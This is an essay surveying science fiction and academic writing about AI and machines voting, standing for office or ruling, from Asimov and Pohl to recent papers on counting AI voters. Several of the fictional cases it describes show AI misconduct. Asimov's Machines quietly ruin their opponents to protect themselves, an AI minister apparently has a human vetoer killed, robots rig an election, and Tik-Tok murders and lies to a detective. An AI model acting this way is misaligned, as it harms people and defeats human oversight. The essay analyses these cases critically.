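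The grammar only half supports him. Multivac does not appear in the sentence, and the nearest singular noun is "Electronic Democracy," so the most natural reading is that the franchise belongs to the system as a whole, not to the citizens. The plot counts against the claim that Multivac decides alone, since Multivac needs Norman's reactions, and the technicians hold him for an extra hour in case it needs more. The sentence also follows Norman's excited thoughts, so the muddle may be his, or a mistake by Asimov or a printer.

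The word "untrammeled," which means unrestricted, is better evidence for Sims. Norman has just spent three days under guard and three hours inside a machine, and when he refused to answer any more questions, the technician told him, "You have no choice, you know." The sentence containing "untrammeled" would be just as ironic with "their" in place of "its."

### A candidate nobody can test

Asimov had already written two stories about machines in government, neither of them a satire. Both appear in *I, Robot* (1950) and center on Susan Calvin, a psychologist who studies robots.

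In "Evidence," first published in 1946, a district attorney named Stephen Byerley runs for mayor. Francis Quinn, a political boss, claims that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat or sleep and that he is therefore a robot, which would be illegal on Earth. The robopsychologist Susan Calvin hands Byerley an apple and he bites into it, but she points out that anyone who built such a good imitation would have given it a stomach. She proposes judging him by his behavior instead. Every robot must obey the Three Laws, so if Byerley breaks one, he is human. If he keeps them, he may be either a robot or a very good man, because the Laws require roughly what decent people do anyway.

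A physical examination would settle the matter, but Byerley refuses one. When an official arrives with a warrant to search the house "belonging to" him, Byerley replies that a robot cannot own property, so the warrant's wording implies that he is human. Like Simak's judge in "How-2," he uses property to decide who is a person. The official secretly takes an X-ray anyway, but the picture is spoiled because Byerley is wearing a shield.

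Then, during a speech to a hostile crowd, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley knocks him down, Calvin announces that Byerley is human, and he wins the election. Later she tells him that a robot may strike a man if the "man" is another robot. Byerley's supposed teacher, who may have built him, had spent the previous months in the country with a laboratory. To rule out that the heckler was a robot, someone would have had to test him, which would have raised the same difficulty. When Byerley dies, he has his body reduced to atoms, so nobody can find out whether he was a robot.

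Calvin hopes Byerley is a robot. She says a robot executive would be incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice, and would step down after a decent term so that people never learned what had ruled them. Quinn's smear is a familiar political dirty trick, but Asimov seriously presents the machine candidate as the better man. If Calvin is right, though, voters chose Byerley because he staged a lie about the campaign's only issue.

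### Machines nobody can vote out

By 2052, in "The Evitable Conflict," Byerley heads a world government and four great Machines direct the economy. War, famine and unemployment are over. But small things are going wrong. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little. Byerley discovers that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit the Machines, and he plans to outlaw the Society and make every manager swear he is not a member.

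Calvin tells him it won't work, because the Machines allow for disobedience. If a Machine wants 80 tons of steel from a director who always makes a quarter more than it asks for, it asks for 64 and gets 80. Since disobedience cannot throw the Machines off, she argues, they must intend the errors. The Machines apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they protect themselves first, by arranging small failures that cost their opponents their positions but do no more harm than necessary. One man's factory goes bankrupt and he takes a lesser job in a rival plant. The canal's engineer resigns after a cave-in that he blames on the Machine.

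Byerley says this means that mankind has lost its own say in its future. "It never had any, really," Calvin replies. She says people were always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war, and now at least something understands those forces. He calls it horrible, and she answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

Sims thinks that Asimov, like Calvin, ultimately favors rule by robots, and the site Asimov Reviews finds a paternalistic attitude in both "The Evitable Conflict" and "Franchise." Calvin gets the last word, which supports Sims's reading. But she has also said that she likes robots considerably better than people, and she admits that her account of the Machines is a guess. No engineer can check their design any longer. "The Evitable Conflict" makes a serious case for benevolent rule by machines, because people lose their votes but gain peace and plenty. "Franchise" hardly makes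 such a case, since Multivac brings more campaigning and a bomb attack on an earlier election.

The objection to that case is that nobody can vote the Machines out. Sims writes that Asimov's peace means giving up representation and accountability, and Philip K. Dick, whom he contrasts with Asimov, thought that was too much to give up. Elections let people remove a ruler without first having to prove that the ruler is wrong. The Machines decide for themselves what harms humanity, and they count opposition to themselves as a harm, so they sideline the people most likely to notice their mistakes. Calvin replies that humanity never had a say, but this doesn't meet the objection. A drought can ruin a farmer, but it can't detect his plans to resist it and have him removed from his job, as the Machines can. Calvin's attempt at reassurance strengthens the objection, because she says that the best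 future for humanity might be a society of rigid castes, and that the Machines would then take people there, preferably without telling them.

Susan Calvin's ideal robot in "Evidence" would have left office after a decent term. Byerley had to face the voters again if he wanted to stay, even if they didn't know what he was. Neither the Machines nor Multivac has a term of office. A candidate in the America of "Franchise" could promise to abolish Multivac, but Multivac would still determine whether he had won.

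## Robots who vote and a robot who runs for Congress: Pohl's "Servant of the People"

In Frederik Pohl's "Servant of the People," Americans still vote for candidates in ordinary elections, but most of the voters are robots. The magazine *Analog* published the story in February 1983, and it was a Hugo Award finalist the next year. Pohl made his name in the 1950s with ironic short stories, and SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik* classes most of them as satires "with a hint of black comedy."

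### The congressman's greatest achievement

Congressman Fiorello O'Hare has served more than twenty terms in the House of Representatives, or over forty years, so he must be at least 65. He enjoys the handshakes, babies and greasy diners of campaigning, though he finds it harder than he used to. Steve (2023), in *SF Stories I’m Reading*, reports that O'Hare is proudest of helping to pass a law that lets robots vote, even those fresh off the assembly line. EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl* calls this law the Robot Equal Rights Amendment and adds that robots now outnumber humans. Then O'Hare and his wife discover that his new opponent, Mayor Thom, is a robot.

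Pohl's robots win equal rights through an amendment named after a real one that had recently failed. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between men and women into the Constitution, was three states short of ratification when its deadline passed in June 1982.

The critic David Langford, reviewing the book in Ansible's *Midas World*, sums up O'Hare's attitude with the phrase "Some of my best friends," which people usually say just before revealing the prejudice they deny. O'Hare built his career on robot rights, but he seems to have grown complacent about robot votes and did not expect a robot to want his seat.

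White politicians in American cities had been in much the same position. Peter Rodino of Newark, New Jersey, helped steer civil rights bills through the House in the 1960s. In 1972, when his district had a Black majority, the Black mayor of neighboring East Orange ran against him in the Democratic primary. Rodino won and was still in Congress when Pohl's story came out.

The robots' path to the vote begins in a much older story, "The Midas Plague" (1954), which Pohl combined with "Servant of the People" and five other pieces in *Midas World* (1983). Cheap fusion power and robot labor produce so many goods that the government forces people to use them up, and the poor have to consume the most. The hero, Morey Fry, thinks of having robots wear out the goods instead. That would be waste if the robots got nothing out of it, so they have "satisfaction circuits" that let them enjoy what they use.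 In Langford's account, the circuits make the robots more human, and they rise from serfs to second-class citizens with the vote. Lem's Congress made washing machines legal persons so that it could punish them, and Pohl's robots acquire feelings for an equally bureaucratic reason, with consequences that the officials in both stories didn't plan for.

### Mayor Thom's platform

According to a reader's summary on the Goodreads page for *Midas World*, Thom says that electing him will free more humans to enjoy life without the burden of politics. The robots' makers programmed them to serve people and spare them drudgery, which Thom thinks includes governing.

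Thom has a point, since much of the work of government is tedious. But people who hand over lawmaking, unlike those who hand over a chore such as ironing, also give up their means of changing the result if they dislike it. In "How-2," the robot Albert applies Thom's reasoning to hobbies when he plans to sell the kits already assembled, but his customers would lose only a weekend pastime. O'Hare is a difficult case for Thom's argument because he likes the work.

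Thom also wants to give less advanced robots fractional votes. The same summary says that O'Hare's law gave the vote to advanced robots, so Thom's proposal would apparently extend it to simpler robots that had none. Humans, already a minority, would then hold an even smaller share of the vote.

Thom's fractional vote for simple robots would remind American readers of the Constitution of 1787, which counted each slave as three-fifths of a person when dividing up House seats. Slaves could not vote, so the fraction increased the power of the states that held them. Thom's plan is more generous, because simple robots would cast their own ballots. But someone would still have to decide which robots were simple, most likely members of Thom's own class.

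The principle behind the plan endangers humans more than the extra votes do. If a robot deserves only half a vote because it is half as clever as Thom, then so does a person who is half as clever. In the comments under Steve's review, one reader compares rights for androids to giving your vacuum cleaner the vote. Another replies that a vacuum cleaner smarter than you perhaps ought to have it, and that its obsession with cleanliness and sewage would at least be about important matters. The joke relies on the same assumption as Thom's fractions, that intelligence earns the vote. O'Hare's law was safer for people like him because it gave even a brilliant robot only one vote.

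Thom's third argument is his opponent's health. From a human candidate this would be a familiar unfair attack, and the Goodreads summary treats it as one, saying that Thom uses O'Hare's humanity against him. Fantasy Literature's *Platinum Pohl* finds the robot so sincere that "one would not hesitate to vote for him," then asks whether we are really comfortable with that. Thom could be sincere and still benefit from the argument. A machine built to spare people pain would worry about an old man who eats diner food while campaigning, and would probably say so whether or not it won him votes. The argument also works against any human candidate, since human bodies wear out and can't simply be fixed with spare parts.

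The two candidates meet in a debate hosted by the League of Women Voters, which American suffragists founded in 1920, just before women won the vote nationwide. During the debate, O'Hare realizes that he has underestimated Thom.

### An election settled by kindness

Robots have enough votes to elect Thom, and his campaign is gaining support, but he doesn't take the seat. Accounts of the ending disagree about why. In EBSCO's version, Thom graciously withdraws after learning that defeat would break O'Hare's heart and might bring on a nervous collapse. SFcrowsnest's *Midas World by Frederick Pohl* also describes the robot side backing down to spare the incumbent's feelings, but wrongly identifies the incumbent as a robot. In another summary, the robot voters change their minds.

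In each version, robots try to spare people pain, and losing would hurt O'Hare badly, so a robot with the power to defeat him has a reason not to. The versions differ in who decides. If Thom withdraws, one robot takes the choice away from voters who were about to elect him, and O'Hare will depend on the tact of whoever runs against him next time. If the voters change their minds, the election goes ahead and a robot majority keeps O'Hare in office out of pity.

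Langford calls the twist "Asimovian," but says that Pohl's robots, unlike Asimov's, are reasonable as well as logical. The Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" also try to do as little harm as possible, but they decide that the good of humanity requires their opponents to lose their jobs, while Thom lets his opponent keep his job.

Thom and the other robots let O'Hare win because little depends on the result. The job O'Hare loves is, in EBSCO's phrase, "prestigious but superfluous." If a congressman still had real work to do, Thom would have to weigh one old man's disappointment against the interests of everyone in the district, and he could hardly give up the seat to be nice if he sincerely believed that he would govern better.

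"Servant of the People" can be read as a story about kindness, and as such it is a pleasant surprise after *R.U.R.* The machines have an overwhelming majority, and they use it to look after someone. One can also argue that O'Hare has lost nothing, because every congressman holds office by permission of the voters and his voters happen to be robots.

O'Hare's voters keep him in office as a kindness, because the job is good for him, whereas voters normally keep a congressman for what he does for them. His human constituents are too few to have saved him by themselves, or to have removed him if the robots had wanted him to stay.

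Another defense is that people designed the robots to be kind, so humans may still exercise authority through that design rather than by voting. This has some merit, but the design did not stop Thom from running. Presumably he thought that retirement would do O'Hare good, and he gave up only when he learned that it wouldn't. On that reading, a robot's opinion of what hurts people decided the result. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who define freedom as not being under anyone's power, use the example of a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because he can do as he pleases only as long as the master stays kind.

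The robots' rule would also have odd effects if they applied it to everyone. They would favor candidates who could least bear losing over those who would take defeat well. In a contest between two humans, they would have to judge which one would be more upset by losing.

Langford thinks the story "almost too underplayed for its own good" and says that Pohl plants several barbs, "none very deeply." Kirkus Reviews (1983) was harsher about the whole book, complaining that the satire often goes astray and that no clear theme emerges. Langford's remark is a fair criticism of how Pohl treats O'Hare, since a fiercer satirist would have punished him for his complacency. But a fiercer ending might have been easier to dismiss, because if Thom had taken the seat, readers could have blamed a power-hungry machine. Instead, everyone behaves well, and readers have to notice for themselves that the people's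 representative has become a hobbyist.

### The mugger with a critic's vocabulary

The robots gain little from having the vote either. In "The Farmer on the Dole," a later story in *Midas World*, most humans have moved to homes in orbit. A farm robot named Zeb loses his job because fewer people on Earth need feeding. An official in Chicago finds him work as a mugger. The few humans who remain want cities to feel like cities, so robots have to play the other inhabitants, including the criminals.

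The official also gives Zeb a new way of talking, since a farmhand's speech would not suit the big city. It comes from a literary critic's vocabulary store because, as she says defensively, "somebody has to use them up." Zeb soon asks whether "the formalisms of textual grammar" are appropriate to mugging. A Goodreads reader notes that the muggers rob students at the Illinois Institute of Technology and spend the money on McDonald's hamburgers. Zeb is supposed to rob only robots, but he twice attacks a human by mistake and ends up in a cell.

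Part of the story parallels the migration of Black Americans out of the South. Some six million left between about 1916 and 1970, many of them for Chicago, and from the 1940s the mechanical cotton picker pushed a good number of them off the land. Zeb also moves from the farm to Chicago, but he is a machine himself, and newer machines are making his kind obsolete.

At the end Zeb becomes a professional labor agitator and leads robots in a crusade for their rights. Langford says that Zeb's rebellion helps reveal "his true niche," and that the ending hides a second, blacker twist. The twist may be that agitating is another job the city has assigned him, as the word "professional" suggests. The city already assigns robots to play muggers, so it might also assign one to play an agitator. The authorities would then have little to fear from the protest, because they chose its leader.

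O'Hare's amendment supposedly made robots equal, yet an official can replace the way Zeb speaks because she has surplus vocabulary to clear. If she can do that to a voter, she could probably change his opinions as well, and a vote does little for a robot whose mind someone else controls. Čapek's Domin had the same kind of control when he planned to build robots that hated foreign robots.

### Humans move into the building

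"The New Neighbors," the last story in the book, takes place in a Chicago apartment building where all the tenants are robots. Lillian and Myron Albright, a friendly human couple, move in. One robot points out that there are only two humans and a couple of hundred robots. Another robot, Gregory, cries "Now there are!" and reminds everyone that the Albrights are organic and might start to reproduce.

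Gregory had little reason to worry. If every couple in the family had four children, and every child found a partner, each generation of the Albrights' descendants would be four times as large as the last. They would still need four generations, or about a century, to outnumber the building's occupants. Čapek's factory, working around the clock, could have made two hundred robots in twenty minutes. The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017) quotes Ryan Calo on the opposite fear, that an AI might make ten million copies of itself every second and expect a vote for each.

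The robots suspect the Albrights of being "block-busters." In the 1950s and 1960s, block-busters were real estate speculators who told white homeowners in Chicago and other cities that Black families were about to move in and that prices would collapse. Frightened owners sold cheaply, and the speculators resold the houses to Black buyers for much more. The buyers had few alternatives, because banks and sellers kept them out of most other neighborhoods. Congress banned the practice in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

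Many white residents moved to the suburbs in what became known as white flight, which one Goodreads reader lists among Pohl's targets. Others tried to drive the newcomers away. In 1951 a crowd of several thousand attacked an apartment building in Cicero, just outside Chicago, after a single Black family tried to move in. Gregory's alarm about reproduction is also a very old complaint about new neighbors.

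In Pohl's story, the robots are prejudiced and the humans are the unwelcome minority. The robots fear that the Albrights will both gentrify the building and ruin the neighborhood. As frightened neighbors often do, they hold beliefs that don't fit together well, since gentrification usually raises rents.

Robots in this story cannot harm humans, so they fill the ventilation system with the smells of rotting garbage, dead rats and cat litter until the Albrights leave. Langford says that the story completes a process that began with O'Hare's election. The robot majority, which would not hurt one man's feelings then, now makes people as uncomfortable as it can without injuring them. This supports the darker reading of O'Hare's victory, because people who hold their place by their neighbors' permission can lose it when the neighbors change their minds.

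The story parodies how the neighbors talked but leaves out most of the damage they did. Most humans in Pohl's future have luxury homes in orbit, so the Albrights presumably have somewhere comfortable to go, but Black families whom white Chicago shut out often paid high rents for crowded, crumbling flats. Langford was discussing O'Hare's story when he made his remark about shallow barbs, but it applies at least as well to Pohl's.

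In "The Lord of the Skies," the humans in orbit still depend on robots, who work at full capacity on a polluted Earth to beam them the energy for their parties. People have let robots take over the voting, the work and nearly all of the planet, and the robots never had to fight for any of it.

### "No way, no how"

Steve admires everything about the story except its premise. He says there is "no way, no how" the United States would let robots vote. His prediction is hard to fault, since a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the Equal Rights Amendment had just failed when the story appeared. Saudi Arabia has granted an android citizenship, but Cato Unbound reports that this was widely derided as a publicity stunt.

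The law is a little less absurd from O'Hare's point of view. Politicians have often extended the vote to people they expected to be grateful. Lord Derby's Conservative government gave the vote to many British working men in 1867, and the Conservatives lost the next election. One commenter under Steve's review offers a more urgent reason, that androids without civil rights might revolt.

A reductio can start from an unlikely premise, or even a false one. A mathematician proves that there is no largest whole number by supposing that there is and then adding 1 to it. Steve makes a similar point when he calls the story a "what if" carried to its logical conclusion and says that this is what serious science fiction is for. Pohl grants robots the vote to see how a champion of equality behaves when his equals outnumber him and one of them wants his job, a test that human politicians have faced without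 robots.

A better objection to a reductio is that the conclusion doesn't follow. Langford asks why nobody in "The Midas Plague" thought sooner of letting robots use up the goods. A Goodreads reader wonders why people would wreck the Earth to power their homes in orbit when they could put the fusion reactors on the Moon. "Servant of the People" is open to the same kind of objection, because equal votes alone do not lead to its ending. Pohl also needs robots that cannot bear to make an old man unhappy, since O'Hare would have had to retire if they had cared only about good government.

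## One machine, one vote: the McSweeney's voters' guide and the problem of counting machines

McSweeney's published "A Voter's Guide to the 2050 Election, Written by Your New Robot Overlords" on October 14, 2022. Like the robots in "Servant of the People," who could win a seat in Congress but give it up out of kindness, its robots have enough votes to win, but they cheat anyway. They assure their human readers that they believe in democracy and want everyone to live together as equals, and then explain how the election will work.

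### The same rules for everyone

Since 1975, federal law has required many American counties to provide ballots in languages other than English, such as Spanish or Navajo. In the McSweeney's guide, the robots print their ballots in C++, Python, Java and Fortran. Humans are entitled to an English ballot but can't get one, because they have to ask a poll worker, and the poll workers are droids that understand only hexadecimal assembly language.

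Under the guide's rules, voters must also prove that they are intelligent, in case someone gives a ballot to an amoeba. They have six milliseconds to find the prime factors of 29,449,747, which are 3,779 and 7,793. A person with a pencil would have to try more than five hundred primes to reach the smaller factor, while a cheap processor could finish in time. Voters must then identify a picture of a bird. Toddlers can do this, but it was long hard for machines, so the robots supply 300,000 bird pictures to learn from, though they give humans no help with the factoring.

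Southern states used literacy tests in much the same way until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended them. The tests officially applied to everyone, but the registrar chose the questions and judged the answers. He could ask a Black applicant to interpret a difficult passage of the state constitution and give a white applicant an easy sentence. The droids seem to have similar discretion. Walkie-talkies vote even though an ordinary one cannot factor anything, so somebody must be exempting them from the test.

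The redistricting joke draws on Pennsylvania's real seventh congressional district, which critics called "Goofy kicking Donald Duck" for its strange shape before the state's supreme court threw out the map in 2018. In the McSweeney's version, a committee of neural networks has joined an Amish town near Philadelphia to a weapons factory outside Pittsburgh, at the other end of the state. The factory has 20,000 radio-tag sensors with one vote each. The district has elected an AI-guided artillery system, and the robots are confident that it represents all its constituents equally, including those who are not missiles. The Amish are especially unlikely to be able to respond by registering their own appliances, because they avoid most modern devices.

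In the McSweeney's guide, the voting machines that count the ballots have pinkie-sworn to stay neutral between humans and machines. Their conflict of interest resembles a real one from 2018, when Georgia's secretary of state, Brian Kemp, oversaw the election that made him governor.

Humans may also run for office, as long as they can literally run from Seattle to Miami. The robots think this is what the Founding Fathers meant by a candidate's fitness. People have crossed the United States on foot in about six weeks, so some humans could cover the distance. But the robots ban water from the route because it can short-circuit the titanium candidates, and a human who takes a drink faces prosecution for attempted murder. Real qualifications for office have usually been financial. Texas charged candidates as much as $8,900 to enter a primary until the Supreme Court struck down the fees in 1972.

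None of these rules bars humans by name. They apply to everyone, whatever their effects, which lawyers call formal equality. Anatole France mocked the idea in 1894 by praising the majestic equality of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The guide's rules exclude humans because each standard is designed around machines and then applied to people as well. A ban on human voters would be obviously unjust, but under these rules a human who complains seems to be asking for special treatment, and anyone who objects to the new school curriculum is a "reverse robophobe."

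The guide's last joke is about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling of June 2022. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, partly because the Constitution does not mention it, and left the matter to the states. The robots notice that the Constitution also does not mention meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, so they let each state decide whether sexual reproduction should remain legal. A ban would eventually leave no human voters.

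### A vote for every device

If the robots dropped the test, the map and the marathon, humans would still lose, because there are so many more devices than people. Suppose a country has H human voters and M voting machines, and each machine's vote is worth w of a human vote. The machines' share of the total is then

wM / (H + wM)

With one million people, 20 million devices and equal votes (w = 1), the machines have 20 million of the 21 million votes, or 95 percent. Fractional votes, like those Mayor Thom proposes for simple robots in Pohl's story, solve the problem only while the number of devices doesn't grow. If each device has a twentieth of a vote, the 20 million devices have one million votes, as many as the people. If the number of devices then doubles, they have two million votes, or 67 percent of the total.

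| Devices (with one million people) | Machines' share at one vote each | Machines' share at 1/20 of a vote each | Weight that would keep the machines at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 5% | 1 |
| 20 million | 95% | 50% | 1/20 |
| 40 million | 98% | 67% | 1/40 |
| 200 million | 99.5% | 91% | 1/200 |

To keep the machines at half of the vote, the government would have to lower the weight every time somebody plugged in another device. If people can keep making machines, a smaller fixed weight only delays the problem. At a thousandth of a vote each, the machines reach half when there are a billion of them.

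It also puts a price on votes. A simple radio tag costs about ten cents and counts as a twentieth of a vote, so a full vote costs two dollars, compared with $120 for each of Čapek's robots. For $2 million, a factory owner could add 20 million tags and raise the machines' share of the vote from half to two-thirds.

A large share of the votes matters only if the machines tend to vote the same way. If half the thermostats supported each party, they would cancel out, and humans would decide the election as before. That is unlikely, since copies of one program with the same information will probably reach the same conclusion. The manufacturer may also be able to change how they all vote overnight with a software update.

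### How many voters is a chatbot?

The formula assumes that somebody can count the machines. Appliances are fairly easy to count, because a fridge has a serial number, but software may be impossible to count. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has pointed out that one process can run on many computers and that many processes can run on one. If officials count computers, a program spread over a thousand of them gets a thousand votes, while a thousand programs sharing one computer get a single vote. If officials count processes instead, anyone can create another voter in less than a second by starting another process.

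The guide's list of voters raises the problem of how to count machines. The robots give one vote to a chatbot, but a company's chatbot may hold a million conversations at once, using the same trained model on thousands of chips. It could count as one voter for the model, several thousand for the chips, or a million for the conversations.

Lawyers have also begun to worry about how to count AIs, because they need to know whom to hold responsible for what an AI does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up its owner's internet connection. The copies work with AI systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that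 approved the connection. An official trying to register these agents as voters would be as confused as the investigators.

Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If each twin cares only about herself, the law has to punish the right one. If both are equally happy whichever of them gets her way, punishing one achieves little, and the law should treat them as a single agent. This makes sense for punishment, but in elections it would take a vote away from a married couple who wanted all the same things. Officials would also have to find out what voters wanted before counting them, and Arbel and colleagues warn that two AI systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

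The problem of counting machines might remain even if a machine clearly deserved a vote. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could be a person in the political sense without being able to feel anything. It would need a sense of justice and its own idea of what is worth pursuing, which they think no current system has. But they also think that such persons would break the assumption behind "one person, one vote" that we can tell how many persons there are. An artificial person might split into identical duplicates, merge them again or restore itself from a saved copy. It could become a million voters the day before an election and a single person again the day after, and each of the million could sincerely say that it was casting only one vote.

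### Voting clones and what to do about them

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machine minds whose interests matter morally. Because software is easy to copy, their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as ours does over centuries. If each had an equal vote, they would soon be an enormous majority of voters and could rewrite the rules on welfare payments and property. Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules we would accept for humans with the same abilities, rather than concluding that people should refuse machine minds the vote out of self-interest.

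If people could pour garden waste into a machine and take out a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how often they did it. If people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones." One possible change is to split one vote equally among the creator and the copies. Someone who made nine copies would then gain no votes, because each of the ten people would have a tenth of a vote.

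This rule works well when the copies are first made. Thirty years later, one of the nine may have a different job, different friends and different politics, but it will still have only a tenth of a vote because it began as a copy. If it then makes nine copies of its own, each will have a hundredth. Human parents also create new voters, but they don't have to share their votes with their children. The rule is even harder to apply to a manufacturer, because a company has no vote to share and could claim that none of its robots were copies by giving each a trivial difference, such as its favorite color.

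Another possibility is to limit how many minds anyone can create. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. It could set quotas, or require creators to put up enough money in advance to support the new minds. Neither would work unless the government knew what was happening on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and suggest sending in a digital inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else it has seen. The inspector would protect privacy only if people could trust whoever had built it.

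Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of minds created illegally, to discourage anyone from making more. Those minds would then lose votes for an offense that someone else committed before they existed. Quotas are an odd remedy for the devices in the guide too, since a government that rationed pacemakers to protect an election would kill some of its human voters.

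A cap limits the machines' total voting power without limiting how many machines are made. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) covers AI systems in online organizations whose members vote by computer. Its design goals include "bounded influence," under which AI voters together may never hold more than a fixed fraction of the voting power. With a cap of one-third, our million people would face at most half a million machine votes, however many devices there were. This fixes the flaw in the fractional vote because each device's weight falls as the number of devices rises.

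But a third of the vote can still decide an election. If the machines voted together, their candidate would need only about a quarter of the human vote to win. Manufacturers would also keep competing for the machines' third, because the cap doesn't limit how much of it one company's devices can hold. A company that made 5 million of the 20 million devices would account for a quarter of the machine electorate, and by making another 20 million it could raise its share to more than 60 percent.

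Officials could count registered companies instead of software. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp," a registered company that humans own and AI systems run, to settle who is liable for harm. A-corps are as easy to count as other companies, but Arbel and colleagues do not suggest giving them votes, and A-corps would make poor voters because anyone could register a thousand of them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes the same objection to giving existing companies votes, since the people in charge of them would then vote several times.

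Counting humans is safer than counting machines. Lavi (2025) proposes in *One Person, One Bot* that every citizen get one AI delegate to read each bill and vote according to the citizen's preferences. The number of votes would equal the number of citizens, however many copies the software made of itself. The delegate might still misjudge its owner, as Multivac might have misjudged Norman Muller, and few people would check hundreds of votes a year. The proposal also gives the bots no say of their own, which is unfair if they are persons rather than tools.

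*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the unfairness with Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an adult human's. She must obey laws she cannot vote on. The company that made her will not even let her develop political opinions, because it does not want to annoy any customers. If Emma is as capable as the people who do vote, it is hard to say why she should have no voice. The fear of being outnumbered is a reason to limit the number of Emmas, but not a reason to deny the first one a vote.

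Shulman and Bostrom are more sympathetic to special protection for humans, which they compare to societies' support for the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They also ask whether such protection would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. To make it last, they suggest designing the digital majority to want to protect human rights and privileges, which could keep humans safe even if they lost every vote.

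They recognize that many people would object to anyone engineering a child's loyalties in this way, but reply that a programmer has to give a machine some preferences, so these may as well be ones with good results. That may justify building a considerate machine. It is less convincing once the machine has a vote, because a company that can make a million voters love the human race can also make them loyal to itself.

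### A queue, a strike and a veto

"Cybernetic Suffrage," a very short story by R.D. Harris published on the fiction site 365tomorrows in May 2020, raises none of these difficulties. An android waits in line to vote at a library while people frown at her. She tells a young woman that androids used to have separate polling places, where they had to submit data from their memories for inspection and then vote under supervision. Now she shows her identification, votes and leaves. In the parking lot, the young woman walks to a car with two children inside and an older woman at the wheel, whom the android takes for her mother. Before getting in, the young woman calls out that she gets funny looks too. The older woman may be her partner, in which case the android has made the kind of assumption people make about androids.

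The android has one body, one set of documents and one place in line, so she is as easy to count as anyone else. The case for her vote therefore looks like the case for every earlier group's. The story would be much harder to write about an android who could send ten thousand copies of herself to the library to vote. Although androids could be counted, they did not have a secret ballot while officials were inspecting their memories.

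Greg Palast, a journalist known for investigating voter purges, instead bases the robots' claim to the vote on their power to strike. In *Let My Robots Vote!*, a Fourth of July column in the Columbus Freepress, probably from 2025, he imagines warehouse robots crossing the Pettus Bridge in Selma and chanting "No vote, no work!" Police beat civil rights marchers on that bridge in March 1965, and the Voting Rights Act followed in August. Palast says people would begin to starve if the robots went on strike for two weeks.

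He then decides that humans choose their presidents so badly that they should leave the choice to a "GenerativeAI Overseer of Democracy," or G.O.D. The column has gone from millions of robot voters to a single AI with the only vote that counts, and Palast doesn't remark on the change. His main target is human voters, whom he insults at some length. He also jokes that an AI would protect humanity because it needs people to supply its electricity and keep its computers cool, though that reason would hold only until robots could do those jobs themselves.

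David K. Scholes gives a human a stronger position in "Budget Surplus," which 365tomorrows published in February 2020. In Canberra in 2096, AI ministers run Australia, but the constitution still requires a human minister at meetings of the spending review committee. The only one available is the Assistant Minister for Elderly Humans. His colleagues want to raise the human retirement age from 80 to 85, although life expectancy has fallen and many people would die before they could retire. When he suggests slower growth in the AI budget, they cut off his power to speak.

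Then the AI capital budget comes up. It has to pass unanimously, so one human vote can block it, however large the machine majority. The minister votes no. A few days later he is dead, officially of a heart attack, and the AI in charge remarks that things will be best when there are none left. When the others ask whether it means human ministers or humans in general, it says it means both.

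## Machines as candidates: Sladek's "Tik-Tok" and Kling's "QualityLand"

Most of Mayor Thom's voters were robots like him, but a machine running where most voters are human has to win them over. Stephen Byerley did this in Asimov's "Evidence" by hiding that he was probably a robot. The candidates in two later novels campaign openly as machines. The title character of John Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983) lies about nearly everything else, while John of Us, the android in Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand* (2017), cannot lie and has a harder campaign.

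### How Tik-Tok gets away with it

Sladek was an American who spent two decades in Britain. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sladek, John T* treats *Tik-Tok* as a companion to his *Roderick* novels, whose robot hero is as innocent as Voltaire's Candide. Tik-Tok shares his name with the mechanical man in the Oz books, and the novel opens with the words "As I move," a pun on Asimov. *Tik-Tok* won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel of 1983, although From the Heart of Europe's *Tik-Tok by John Sladek* argues that the prize should have gone to Gene Wolfe.

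Tik-Tok works for a suburban family as a servant and house painter. Like all domestic robots, he is supposed to have "asimov circuits" that hold him to the Three Laws. One day, while painting a mural indoors, he sees a blind girl playing in the mud outside. He kills her and, according to SuperSummary's *Tik-Tok*, uses her blood in the mural. When a detective calls that afternoon about her disappearance, Tik-Tok says he has not seen her.

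Tik-Tok's owners dislike the mural, but an art critic hires him as a painter, and he becomes successful. If the mural is what impressed the critic, he mistook evidence of a murder for a sign of talent. The detective makes a simpler mistake by questioning the robot as a possible witness without considering him a suspect. Grayman14 (2015), in *Tik-Tok*, quotes the narrator's explanation of why nobody believes in a killer robot: "Who would want to hear that his toaster was plotting to kill him?"

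Tik-Tok then tries as many kinds of evil as he can think of. He blows up an airliner and writes to bereaved relatives, taunting them about the insurance money. He carries out a series of profitable robberies with an old acquaintance, a pirate named Smiling Jack, and then murders him. He goes on to build a company, and nobody seems to ask where a robot got the money.

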